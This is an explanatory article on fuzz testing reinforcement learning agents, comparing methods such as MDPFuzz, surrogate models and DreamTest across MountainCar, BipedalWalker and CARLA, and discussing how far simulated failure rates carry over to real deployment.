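# Testing Reinforcement Learning Agents in Realistic Environments Instead of Toy Tasks

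## Fuzz testing, reinforcement learning agents and the kinds of test environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number that rates the outcome. Over many repetitions, it changes its behaviour to increase the total of these numbers. Fuzz testing is a software engineering technique in which a tool feeds a program many generated inputs and records the ones that make it fail. Software engineers now also use it on trained agents, generating many situations and looking for those in which the agent hits another car, falls over or never reaches its destination.

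Most of this work uses small benchmark tasks or simulators. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) call on researchers to evaluate such methods under realistic deployment conditions, not only on toy benchmarks. This raises the question of how far failures, failure rates and rankings of methods found in a toy environment still hold where the agent will be deployed.

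### The Markov decision process

*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a testing tool, explains the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with an agent that learns to land a spaceship. The state is the complete situation at one moment, including things the agent cannot sense. The observation is what the agent does sense, here its position, angle, angular velocity, and whether the landing legs touch the ground. The agent has four actions (fire the main engine, fire the left thruster, fire the right thruster, or do nothing). Each action brings a transition to a new state and a reward, here for coming down in the target area. The policy is the rule for choosing actions, now usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to a landing, a crash or a time limit.

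The formal version is the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward. "Markov" refers to an assumption: the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. Training looks for the policy π that gives the largest expected sum of discounted rewards:

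max over π of E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is worth about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

The E in the formula is an average over starting states and chance events, so it can be high even if the policy fails badly from a few starting states. The formula also omits anything the designer left out of R. Gross and colleagues describe a spaceship agent whose reward puts too much weight on landing fast, so the agent hits the surface at high speed. A tester wants to find such cases before anyone relies on the agent.

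### From fuzzing programs to fuzzing policies

*Rainfuzz*, a paper on a fuzzer for ordinary software, describes the goal of fuzzing as uncovering bugs such as crashes by giving a program a wide range of inputs. Many of these bugs could become security vulnerabilities. The programme of ISSTA (2025), a software-testing conference, includes GzFuzz, a fuzzer for the robot simulator Gazebo. GzFuzz generated commands for the simulator and found an average of 9.6 distinct bugs in Gazebo's own code in 12 hours. A fuzzer for reinforcement learning could run on the same simulator, but it would assume the simulator works correctly and look for faults in the policy that controls the simulated robot.

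When a policy is under test, the test input is the initial state of the environment rather than a file or a command. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) describe a test case in which the tester sets this initial state, the agent interacts with the environment step by step until it reaches a final state, and a rule called the test oracle determines whether the result is a pass or a failure. Everything that happens after the initial state depends on both the policy and the environment. Papers in this field often use "crash" for any failure, even when a car only arrives too late.

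Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) chose to change only the start of each episode in *MDPFuzz*, although a tester could in principle interfere later as well. If the tester rearranges the traffic in the middle of a drive, cars jump from one place to another between two frames, and a collision that follows may be impossible on a real road. Rearranging the traffic before the drive begins keeps the rest of the episode coherent. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a fuzzer that changes only the start may miss some bugs.

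The length of the episode also changes what counts as a bug. Earlier testers of neural networks often looked for inconsistency, such as an image classifier changing its answer when rain appears in the picture. Pang and colleagues checked whether this approach works for a driving agent. They ran a driving policy 1,000 times for ten seconds, or 100 frames, and forced the steering hard to the left or right in some of the frames. When they forced one frame in a hundred, no run ended in a collision, because the policy steered back. With a tenth of the frames forced, 2.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision, and with half of them forced, 11.5 per cent did. A single bad decision is therefore weak evidence that an agent is dangerous, so their oracles flag concrete bad states, such as a collision or a fall.

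The fuzzer may also generate a situation in which no agent could succeed. If it places a wall directly in front of a moving car, the collision is not evidence that the agent drives badly. An input is valid if the task can be done, but checking this directly is impractical when dozens of numbers describe the scene. Kang and colleagues instead train or obtain a second, stronger policy for the same task and count a failure only if this reference policy succeeds from the same start. This check is conservative because it excludes solvable cases on which both policies fail as well as impossible ones, so it misses weaknesses the two policies share.

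Ordinary fuzzers often choose inputs using code coverage, the share of the program's lines run so far. A neural network performs much the same arithmetic for any input, so fuzzers for policies need other signals. Failures can also be harder to reproduce. Mazouni and Gotlieb report that, as far as they know, nobody can fully control the randomness of the driving simulator CARLA, where vehicles pick a direction at random when they enter an intersection. The same test input may therefore end in a collision in one run and a safe arrival in another.

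### MountainCar, BipedalWalker and CARLA

The table shows three environments that recur in the literature on fuzzing agents, as Kang and colleagues set them up. They chose agents that were hard to make fail, and the failure rates come from 1,000 randomly generated configurations for each agent.

| | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive an underpowered car out of a valley | Walk on two legs over rough ground | Drive a route through city traffic |
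| Numbers in the test input | 2 | 15 | 66 |
| Numbers that the fuzzer varies | 1 (position) | 15 | 63 |
| Failure | Car has not passed 0.5 within 200 steps | Robot falls within 300 steps | Collision, or no arrival within 200 steps |
| Failure rate of the policy under test | 1.1% | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| Failure rate of the reference policy | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |

MountainCar is small enough to write out. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page, part of the documentation for the Gymnasium library of environments, traces the task to a 1990 doctoral thesis by Andrew Moore. The whole state is a position x between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity v between −0.07 and 0.07. The agent chooses a = 0 (accelerate left), 1 (coast) or 2 (accelerate right), and the environment computes

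v′ = v + 0.001 (a − 1) − 0.0025 cos(3x)

x′ = x + v′

Each step gives a reward of −1. The car's engine is too weak to climb the right-hand hill from rest, so the car has to reverse up the left-hand hill first and use the momentum from rolling back down.

Suppose the tester's input is x = −0.5 and v = 0, near the valley floor, and the policy under test is a deliberately poor one that always accelerates right. In the first step, the engine adds 0.001 to the velocity and the slope subtracts about 0.00018, so the car moves to −0.49918. It gains speed until about x = −0.39, where the slope cancels the engine. After 38 steps it stops near −0.27, rolls back to about where it started, and repeats this motion until the 200-step limit. The oracle compares the furthest point, −0.27, with the required 0.5 and reports a failure.

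The tester then checks whether the input was valid by running the reference policy from the same start. This policy accelerates right at first and afterwards always in the direction the car is already moving. The car again climbs to −0.27, then swings back up the left-hand hill, turns at −1.17 after 84 steps, and passes 0.5 on about the 124th. The task was possible, so the poor policy caused the failure, and the fuzzer stores (−0.5, 0) as a failing input. In a real test, the only differences are that a trained network replaces the poor policy and the fuzzer repeats the procedure many thousands of times.

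Kang and colleagues vary only the car's position and keep its velocity fixed because, they say, some combinations would be invalid, such as starting at the valley floor with zero velocity. This is odd, since the Farama Foundation documents that every standard episode starts at rest on the valley floor, with x between −0.6 and −0.4, and the example above shows that a car can get out from there in good time. The restriction does little harm, but it limits the search to one dimension.

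BipedalWalker is a simulated robot with two legs and four motorised joints, at the hips and knees. According to the Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker* page, the agent observes 24 numbers, including the angle and speed of the body, the positions of the joints, whether each leg touches the ground, and ten distance readings from a simulated laser. None of these numbers gives its coordinates. The agent earns reward for moving forward, loses 100 points for a fall, and loses a little for motor effort. The test input describes the terrain, which the agent discovers only as it walks. Pang and colleagues mutate the sequence of ground types, such as flat, stairs and stump. They keep the first 20 frames flat so that the robot does not fail at once, and put a flat stretch between any two hurdles so that a good walker can pass them. The standard task allows 1,600 steps. A test that stops after 300 steps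 covers only the start of the course, so it misses later falls.

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built CARLA as an open-source simulator for developing, training and validating urban driving systems. It includes streets, buildings and vehicles, and users can configure the sensors and weather. A server computes the physics and images, while a separate Python program sets up the scenario and controls the vehicles. *CARJAN* (2025), which describes a tool for building traffic scenarios in CARLA, notes that small scripting errors can make the simulator stop abruptly without a clear diagnosis. Kang and colleagues use 66 numbers to set the start and end of the route, the weather, the initial state of the agent's car and the positions of the other vehicles.

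Not all "CARLA" results come from the same test, however. Pang and colleagues mutate the positions and angles of 100 vehicles and count only collisions as failures. The version that Mazouni and Gotlieb re-ran takes 406 numbers as input.

### From toy task to deployment

These environments are part of a range that runs from toy tasks to the deployment environment. Toy tasks are small and fully specified, and they take little compute to run. High-fidelity simulators model physics, sensors and other actors in detail. A physical replica is a real machine in an artificial setting, such as a robot in a laboratory or a car on a closed track. The deployment environment is where the agent will be used, and it includes customers, weather and wear on equipment.

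Toy tasks have advantages for testing. In *TOYBOX*, a paper on rebuilt Atari games for testing agents, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) point out that the best possible policy in a simple grid world can be computed exactly, which gives the tester a standard to measure against. Sometimes the tester can also search the whole input space. Mazouni and Gotlieb did this for a lunar-landing task whose input is just the two components of an initial push. They ran the policy from four million evenly spaced starts and obtained a complete map of its failures, which occupied about 0.5 per cent of the space. Such a search is impossible in CARLA, because even if each of the 63 varied numbers could take only two values, there would be about nine quintillion combinations.

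More realistic environments also tend to run more slowly. Pang and colleagues found that a simple aircraft simulation takes about 6 milliseconds to compute one second of flight, so a tester can simulate more than 150 seconds of flight per second. A physical replica runs in real time, and someone has to return the machine to the start after each episode, or repair it. A fuzzer that needs 100,000 episodes to find failures may therefore be excellent on MountainCar but useless on a physical track.

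How an environment is classified also depends on what the agent is for. Foley and colleagues note that with Atari games, testing and deployment are effectively the same, since the researcher trains an agent on a game and then shows how well it plays that game. If an agent will only ever play Breakout, overfitting to the game does no harm unless someone treats the result as evidence about other settings.

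### Four senses of "realistic"

A test environment can be realistic in one respect and unrealistic in another, so realism does not simply increase from toy tasks to deployment. People who ask for realistic tests may have quite different deficiencies in mind.

The most familiar sense of realism concerns dynamics, the P of the Markov decision process, or whether the environment responds to an action as the real one would. MountainCar, for example, has no friction, wheel slip or delay between a command and its effect. Realistic graphics don't guarantee realistic dynamics. Foley and colleagues rebuilt Breakout until people could hardly tell its screen from the original's, yet they found it nearly impossible to reproduce the original physics, bugs included, because so much of it is implemented in hardware and lookup tables.

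Every real setting has an operating distribution, which is how often each situation occurs there, and a simulator with perfect physics can still get this distribution wrong. The 7.2 per cent in the table is a rate per randomly generated configuration, so converting it into failures per thousand kilometres would require knowing how often real traffic resembles each configuration. Fuzzers depart further from the real distribution by design, because they favour situations in which the agent does badly.

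Tests also differ in how much of the system they include. Testers often study a neural-network variant of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and Pang and colleagues test it by setting the positions and speeds of the planes. In an aircraft, instruments have to estimate those quantities, other software passes them on, and a person or machine has to carry out the manoeuvre. A test of the policy alone misses faults in all of these steps. In the spaceship example of Gross and colleagues, a corrupted reading overstates the altitude, so the agent fires its thrusters too late. With exact readings, the same policy might land safely every time. The driving agents of Pang and colleagues take in simulated camera images, so those tests cover somewhat more of the product, but they still leave out problems with a real camera, such as dirt on the lens.

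Finally, failures can be more or less realistic. In the toy task where a car must leave a valley, taking 201 steps counts as a failure but harms nobody. Kang and colleagues want the crashes that a fuzzer finds to correspond to meaningful safety risks or to functional requirements, such as changing lanes or overtaking. Their 2026 rule for CARLA counts both collisions and late arrivals as failures, whereas the 2021 rule from Pang and colleagues counts only collisions. A car that waits behind a stationary lorry until the time limit therefore passes under the 2021 rule, but fails under the 2026 rule if the reference policy gets past in time.

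## How fuzzers for reinforcement learning agents work

Most fuzzers for trained agents repeatedly take a starting situation from a pool, change it slightly, run an episode from the changed version, and use the result to decide whether to add that version to the pool. The methods differ in which situations they change, which ones they keep, and how many episodes they need. Several later fuzzers build on MDPFuzz, the method of Pang and colleagues, and many authors use it as a baseline.

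### MDPFuzz step by step

MDPFuzz treats the agent as a black box. It records the sequence of states and the total reward for each episode, and needs no access to the network that chooses the actions.

The fuzzer begins by drawing a stock of random starts. Pang and colleagues spent two hours on this before each test, and of all the starts they drew for the reinforcement learning agent in CARLA, only one led to a collision. For every start s in the stock, MDPFuzz then estimates how sensitive the agent is to small changes. It runs one episode from s and another from s + Δ, where Δ is a small random change, and computes

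sensitivity(s) = | r(s) − r(s + Δ) | / ‖Δ‖

Here r is the total reward of an episode and ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change. Suppose a MountainCar policy gets out of the valley in 124 steps from x = −0.50 and in 130 steps from x = −0.49. Each step reduces the reward by one point, so the rewards are −124 and −130, and the sensitivity is 6 / 0.01 = 600. A high sensitivity means a small shift changes the outcome a lot, so another shift may turn a success into a failure.

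The main loop ran for 12 hours in the original experiments:

1. Select a start from the stock with a probability proportional to its sensitivity. A start with a sensitivity of 600 comes up three times as often as one with 200.
2. Mutate it by adding a little random noise, for example to the positions of the vehicles.
3. Run an episode from the mutated start.
4. If the oracle reports a failure, store the start as a failing input. Otherwise, add it to the stock if the episode earned less reward than the one from the original start, or if its sequence of states looks new.

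The reward rule lets the fuzzer approach a failure gradually. If the car runs a red light without crashing, the drive earns less reward than one with no violations, so the fuzzer keeps that drive's starting state and changes it again.

To judge whether a sequence of M states looks new, MDPFuzz estimates how densely earlier episodes cover that part of the space:

p(s₀, …, s_{M−1}) = p(s₀) × ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ), for t = 0 to M − 2

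Each ratio is the density of the next state given the present one. The Markov assumption lets the fuzzer multiply these ratios and ignore everything earlier in the episode. A low product means few earlier episodes looked like this one.

The densities come from two Gaussian mixture models, which describe data as a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves, each with its own centre and spread. One model estimates p(sₜ), or how common a single state is among the episodes so far, and the other estimates p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁), or how common a pair of successive states is. This is simpler than modelling whole episodes. In the CARLA test, an episode has 100 frames of 17 numbers each, or 1,700 in total, while the two models handle only 17 and 34 numbers at a time.

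Pang and colleagues illustrate the rule with a threshold of 0.01. A new sequence has a density of 0.008, which is below the threshold, so the fuzzer keeps it and updates both models. The density at that point then rises to 0.048, and similar sequences no longer count as new. The calculation takes 0.25 seconds however many episodes the fuzzer has processed, whereas comparing a new sequence with 3,000 stored ones takes 157 seconds.

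A fixed threshold is hard to set for this formula because densities, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1, and a product of 99 ratios can become enormous or shrink to almost zero. Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues reviewed the released code and found that it caps every ratio at 1.

In 12 hours, MDPFuzz found about 162 collisions from 3,477 mutated starts in CARLA, and about 136 from 161,543 in the aircraft task ACAS Xu. Novelty seemed to help. Without it, the aircraft search found almost nothing after four hours and then ran out of starts to change, while the full version found 37 more failures in the remaining eight hours. (Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues later found that the version without novelty usually does better.)

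### Other ways to guide the search

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) introduced CureFuzz, which replaces the mixture models with a measure of curiosity. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the method uses two neural networks. One keeps its random initial weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on the states that the agent visits. The second network's error is larger on unfamiliar states, so it serves as a novelty score. CureFuzz balances this score against the chance of a crash when it selects the next starting state.

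SeqDivFuzz is designed to save time by stopping episodes that are too similar to stored reference sequences. It estimates the similarity while the agent is still running, using a Siamese network, which passes two inputs through the same weights and compares the results. Stopping early can miss a new ending when an episode begins like many others.

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies quality-diversity search, which looks for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. It describes each test input, a starting state, by what the policy does from there. It uses two algorithms, MAP-Elites and Novelty Search. MAP-Elites divides the possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best input found for each cell. For a walking robot, the axes might be average speed and body angle. Novelty Search favours behaviours far from those already seen. The tester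 has to choose the measures of behaviour by hand for both, and a poor choice can put quite different falls in the same MAP-Elites cell.

Another approach generates starting states from scratch with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into examples that resemble its training data. According to Kang and colleagues, the diffusion-based fuzzer first learns from normal trajectories and is then fine-tuned with a reward for starting states that lead to final states it has not seen before. *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (2024) notes that this fine-tuning continues throughout testing. Such a generator could in principle learn from logs of real traffic, but if its training data comes from a simulator, it learns what is normal in the simulator.

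Reward does little to guide a fuzzer when the agent performs well. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out that every successful episode of Cart Pole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, earns exactly the same reward. A fuzzer that looks for slightly lower rewards therefore finds no differences to guide its search until the pole falls. Their method, Prior Random Testing, ignores reward and uses the tester's idea of what makes the task hard, such as larger obstacles for a walking robot or more vehicles on the road for a driving agent.

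The method also spreads tests out, because an agent can pass a hard case and fail an easier one. Suppose the input is one number between 0 and 1, and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The method next tries 1, which is furthest from its nearest tested point, at a distance of 0.3, and then 0.5. If the input has several numbers, the method makes this choice for one number at a time. This procedure favours the edges of the range, so the tester supplies a mapping that moves the edges to where the hard cases are. Lin and colleagues report that the method finds a first failure with less than half the resources random testing needs.

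The hard case they list for MountainCar is a start in the middle of the valley with no velocity, which is the kind of start that Kang and colleagues rule out as invalid.

### Predicting failures to save runs

All the methods so far run the agent from a start to find out the result. A surrogate is a model that predicts the result using little compute, so the tester runs only the starts for which it predicts a likely failure.

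Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, developed this idea for agents that rarely fail. If a car crashes once in 100 million miles, finding one crash by random testing takes about 100 million miles. They trained a failure predictor on data from the agent's training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often, and used the predictor to select starting conditions for testing the finished agent. In two experiments, this method found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples than random testing. The reduction depends on weak and strong versions of an agent failing in similar situations. Pang and colleagues object that a predictor trained on old failures may miss new kinds of failure.

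Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, turned the idea into a search tool called INDAGO. It uses the training log to train a small neural network to predict whether a starting configuration will lead to failure. A search algorithm then changes configurations to raise the predicted chance of failure, usually starting from ones that failed in the log. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) adds a second goal of making the configurations differ from one another, so that the search does not return many copies of one problem.

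INDAGO's network sees how an episode began and whether it failed, and nothing in between. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, use the steps in between as well. They train a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will develop, and have it play out an imagined episode from each candidate start. The model converts the starting configuration into an internal state. At every step it predicts the agent's action, advances the internal state, and estimates the probability d that the episode ends now and a failure score y. The real agent and the simulator take no part. Because one start can lead to different episodes, the model plays K versions and averages them:

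score(c) = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ eₖ,ₜ yₖ,ₜ

eₖ,ₜ = (1 − dₖ,₁)(1 − dₖ,₂) … (1 − dₖ,ₜ₋₁) dₖ,ₜ

The weight e is the probability that version k of the episode ends at step t. If the model gives a 10 per cent chance of ending at the first step and a 50 per cent chance at the second if the episode gets that far, the second step gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The failure score therefore counts most at the steps where the episode is likely to end. Xu and colleagues use the scores only to rank starts, because they showed the model more failures in training than occur naturally.

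The DreamTest evaluation used three simulated tasks. The ranking measure in the table is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the failure rate for a random one. "Best rival" means the strongest of the other surrogates. To find new failures, each method proposed 50 starts, and the count excludes failures already in the log.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
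|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Park in a given slot | Keep a simulated body upright | Drive round a track using a camera |
| Numbers in the test input | 24 | 47 | 24 |
| Failures in the training log | 132 of 5,099 | 836 of 12,000 | 663 of 5,779 |
| Failure rate when the final agent re-ran logged starts | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| Ranking quality, DreamTest | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.422 |
| Ranking quality, best rival | 0.061 | 0.177 | 0.304 |
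| New failures in 50 runs, DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| New failures in 50 runs, best rival | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The gains are clearest on DonkeyCar. On Humanoid, the difference in new failures could be due to chance (p = 0.10). MDPFuzz found fewer than one new failure in 50 runs on Parking and DonkeyCar, and at most four on Humanoid. A limit of 50 runs is harsh for a method designed to run thousands of episodes, but it is fair if each episode requires a physical robot.

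When Xu and colleagues removed the step of imagining the episode and predicted failure directly from the model's representation of the start, ranking quality on DonkeyCar fell from 0.393 to 0.177 (on the original log labels). On Humanoid it hardly changed, probably because the initial posture largely determines whether the body falls.

A better predictor can also make a search worse. On DonkeyCar, a genetic algorithm guided by DreamTest produced 36.8 failures per 50 runs, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of failures in the log. The search began at known failures, and the model correctly rated them as dangerous, so there was little reason to move away from them.

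The training logs were partly out of date. An agent continues to learn after each logged episode, so it may later pass from a starting configuration where it once failed. Xu and colleagues re-ran 4,547 of the Parking configurations with the final agent. Of those logged as failures, 71 passed, or about 60 per cent. Another 20 configurations changed from pass to failure. Earlier evaluations of surrogates had treated the old labels as correct.

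Learning does not explain all of these changes, because an agent that had only improved would not fail so many cases logged as passes. On Humanoid, 439 cases logged as failures later passed, but 406 logged as passes later failed. On DonkeyCar, more labels changed to failure than to success. Some changes may be due to chance, since the same start can lead to different outcomes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that labels from a single run are noisy.

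DreamTest is attractive for physical testing because the search needs few runs, and Xu and colleagues expect the greatest savings there. However, they tested it only in simulators. The model learns its physics from the training log, so if that log comes from a simulator with unrealistic tyre grip, the imagined car will have unrealistic grip too. A log from a real machine would avoid this but would require recording thousands of episodes.

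### Deciding when a failure counts

After the oracle reports a failure, a separate check must decide whether the agent was at fault. Pang and colleagues count a failure as a bug only if an optimal policy would have avoided it from the same starting state. Nobody has an optimal policy for CARLA, so they rely on the test setup. The agent's car starts at rest and the other vehicles will not cause a crash, so stopping always prevents a collision.

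This argument works only because their oracle does not count late arrivals as failures. Under Kang and colleagues' 2026 rule, standing still is no longer a solution, so the tester needs other evidence that the route can be driven.

The reference policy provides that evidence, but the tester must discard every start from which both policies fail. Suppose a lorry blocks a narrow street, and the only way through is to reverse and take a side road, as a competent human driver would. If neither policy has learned to reverse, both wait until time runs out. The tester then discards the case, because the check cannot distinguish it from one in which the street has no exit at all.

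On random starts in CARLA, the tested agent fails 7.2 per cent of the time and the reference policy 2.5 per cent, so the check can discard at most about 35 per cent of the tested agent's failures. It would discard that many only if the tested agent also failed on every start where the reference policy fails. Some of those starts may be impossible, so the share of genuine failures discarded is probably smaller. On the two simpler tasks, the reference policies never failed on 1,000 random starts. But fuzzers look for unusual starts, where both the tested agent and the reference policy may do worse.

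The problem grows as the tested agent improves. If the CARLA reference policy were tested against an identical copy of itself and outcomes were repeatable, both would fail on the same starts. The tester would then count no failures, even though the policy fails on one random start in forty. Using several reference policies trained in different ways would reduce the problem, as would using a human driver or a slow planning program, as long as they do not all share the same weakness.

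A second agent can also show that the tested one is wasteful. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, call their approach self-referential differential testing because the second agent learns from records of the first. Their tool, Delta, first runs an ordinary fuzzer and saves every episode. It then trains a "challenger" on these records by offline reinforcement learning, which means learning from stored data without further practice. Finally, it fuzzes again and runs both agents from each start. It reports a problem whenever

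r(challenger) > r(tested agent) + δ

He and colleagues set the threshold δ to zero in all their experiments, so any advantage for the challenger counted as a problem. In MountainCar, getting out one step sooner is enough. Delta found an average of 2,518 such problems per environment across five simulated tasks, but that count is little indication of how serious they were. He and colleagues also argue that if the challenger cannot do better, the tested agent must be close to optimal. This claim is too strong, because the challenger learned only from the tested agent's own behaviour and may never have seen a better strategy.

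### What the methods demand of the environment

Every method in the table works only if the tester can choose how an episode begins. Random testing needs little else except enough episodes to find a failure by chance.

| Method | What guides it | What it needs from the environment |
|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | Reward, sensitivity and novelty | Thousands of cheap episodes, repeatable outcomes, numeric inputs, a dense reward, recorded states |
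| CureFuzz | Novelty of visited states | Many cheap episodes, recorded states |
| SeqDivFuzz | Difference from stored sequences | Many cheap episodes, states available during the run, a safe way to stop early |
| Quality-diversity search | Variety of behaviour | Many cheap episodes, repeatable outcomes, measurable behaviour |
| Diffusion generator | Novelty of final states | Many cheap episodes, numeric inputs, examples of normal episodes |
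| Prior Random Testing | Difficulty and distance from earlier tests | Numeric inputs with known ranges |
| INDAGO | Predicted failure | Numeric inputs, a log of starts and outcomes, few episodes for the search |
| DreamTest | Predicted course of the episode | Numeric inputs, a step-by-step training log, few episodes for the search |
| Delta | Reward of a second agent | Many cheap episodes, repeatable outcomes, a reward that measures what matters, identical starts for both agents |

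A dense reward gives feedback throughout the episode instead of only at the end. Real systems can sometimes supply one, although someone has to install the instruments. Pang and colleagues consider the reward easy to obtain because testers can calculate it from observed states. A simulator provides those states exactly, but on a road the tester has to measure the distance to every nearby car, with some error. A delivery robot may record only that the parcel arrived.

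Testers can also control some numeric inputs. They can choose the height of a step or the weight of a load, and can list the possible values. Weather is numeric too, but testers on a test track cannot set the rain to 40 per cent.

Testers cannot set up arbitrary, exact starting states in a real setting. In CARLA, one command places 100 vehicles at chosen positions and angles. On a closed track, a team might place a handful of cars, each within some tolerance, and on a public road it controls almost none of them. This is a particular problem for MDPFuzz, because the team cannot reproduce a small change Δ if it cannot place the cars that precisely.

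Outcomes also can't be repeated exactly. Suppose the rewards of episodes from an identical start are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Two such episodes differ in reward by about 1.13σ on average, even if Δ has no effect. The estimated sensitivity is then about 1.13σ / ‖Δ‖, which grows as the change gets smaller. With σ = 5 and ‖Δ‖ = 0.01, this gives about 560, almost as high as the 600 in the MountainCar example. Averaging over repeated runs would reduce the error but multiply the number of episodes.

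The remaining obstacle to using these methods on physical systems is the time each test takes. MDPFuzz tried 3,477 mutated starts in 12 hours of CARLA, or about one every 12 seconds. If a team on a track needed ten minutes to run and reset each test, the same number would take 24 days without a break. Fifty tests chosen by a surrogate would take a little over eight hours. Surrogates and Prior Random Testing are therefore the most plausible of these methods for physical systems, but a tester must still be able to set up the cases they propose.

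### Are tests realistic if only the start changes?

MDPFuzz changes only the initial state and checks that state before the run. Pang and colleagues claim that this keeps its tests realistic. They are partly right, since the resulting sequence is coherent, but it can follow the simulator's rules perfectly without resembling anything on a real road.

The start may also be implausible. In one of their examples, the car stands still near a fence, accelerates without steering, and hits the fence after five seconds, when it could have turned left or reversed. This is certainly a fault in the policy, but whether it matters in use depends on how often the car would be in that position, which the test does not measure. Pang and colleagues report that all the mutated starts in CARLA passed the simulator's own validation, but this is weak evidence that such positions ever occur in real traffic.

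The aircraft test has a similar weakness. Pang and colleagues limit speeds to 1,100 feet per second, which they describe as normal for the neural-network version of ACAS Xu. That is about 1,200 kilometres per hour, while an airliner cruises at roughly 900, so the limit reflects the software's range more than the speeds of ordinary traffic.

Pang and colleagues also found that, in all five agents, neural network activity differed clearly between episodes that ended in failure and normal episodes, although the starts looked ordinary. They conclude that the fuzzer reaches rarely used parts of the agent's logic. But an agent might show the same difference in a situation unlike anything it will meet in deployment. The comparison also includes states from later in the episode, when the car may already be heading for a collision, so it is little evidence of whether the start was realistic.

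Changing only the start of an episode can make tests less realistic by leaving out common situations. Every CARLA test begins with the agent's car at rest, and the tests of the reinforcement learning agent last ten seconds. The car can reach only the speeds and places it can get to from a standstill in that time, which leaves out most motorway driving. Real episodes also contain interruptions, such as a child running into the road or a sensor failing halfway through a journey. A start-only fuzzer can test these only if the simulator already produces them or the tester can schedule them in the starting configuration. Scheduling a child to step out after six seconds would keep the episode coherent, because the child would walk into view instead of appearing between two frames.

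## What theory says about carrying test results from one environment to another

Even when a test starts from a plausible situation, its outcome depends on the simulator's physics, which never match real physics exactly. A tester who knows how large the simulator's error is at each step can use probability theory to calculate a limit on the difference between the simulated and real failure rates.

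### How errors build up over an episode

Suppose the same agent drives from the same starting states in a simulator and on a real road. In each state, the simulator has one probability distribution over the next states and the road has another. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If a braking car stops in time with probability 0.90 in the simulator and 0.88 on the road, and otherwise skids, the distance is (0.02 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.02. The remaining 0.98 is the overlap between the two distributions.

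Now suppose the distance is at most d at every step, whatever the state and action. The bound follows from imagining pairs of episodes, one simulated and one real:

1. Both episodes in a pair begin in the same state. The next-state distributions overlap by at least 1 − d, so it is possible to match the episodes in such a way that both move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − d.
2. In the pairs that are still together, the policy faces the same situation twice, so at least 1 − d of these pairs stay together for another step. After two steps, the share is at least (1 − d)².
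3. After H steps, at least (1 − d)^H of the pairs have passed through exactly the same states, so either both episodes failed or neither did.
4. The failure probabilities can therefore differ only because of the other pairs:

difference in failure probability ≤ 1 − (1 − d)^H

In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) prove the key step, that at least a fraction 1 − d of the overlap remains from one time step to the next.

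The CARLA tests that Kang and colleagues ran had a length of H = 200. With d = 0.001, the bound is then 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.181, or about 18 percentage points, so a failure rate of 7.2 per cent in the simulator would be compatible with any real rate from zero to about 25 per cent. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would require a simulator with d below about 0.00005.

Comparing two agents doubles the uncertainty, because the simulator may overestimate one agent's performance and underestimate the other's. With the same numbers, the agent that does better in the simulator is certain to do better on the road only if it leads by more than about 36 percentage points.

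### Why the bound is often too loose

An example adapted from Lobel and Parr shows that the worst case is possible. The agent never fails on the road, but at every step in the simulator it has a 0.001 probability of falling into a hole it cannot leave. After 200 steps, it has failed in 18.1 per cent of the simulated episodes. So nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the environment. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from how developers train simulators rather than from a tighter proof.

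Most errors do less damage than this because the agent can recover from them. In Pang and colleagues' steering test, for example, forcing a tenth of the frames led to collisions in only 2.3 per cent of runs. If each frame has a 10 per cent chance of being forced, the next-state distribution changes by up to 0.1 per step, and the bound allows a difference of more than 99.9 percentage points over 100 frames.

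Total variation also treats tiny errors like large ones. Suppose the slope term in MountainCar were 0.002501 in reality and 0.0025 in the simulator. Starting from x = −0.5, the two cars would be less than a ten-millionth of a unit apart after the first step and would follow practically the same path out of the valley. But both environments are deterministic, so their next-state distributions don't overlap, which makes d = 1, and the bound permits any difference. Measuring the distance between the next states instead works well if nearby states lead to nearby outcomes. Collisions often violate this condition, because a few centimetres can separate a near miss from a crash.

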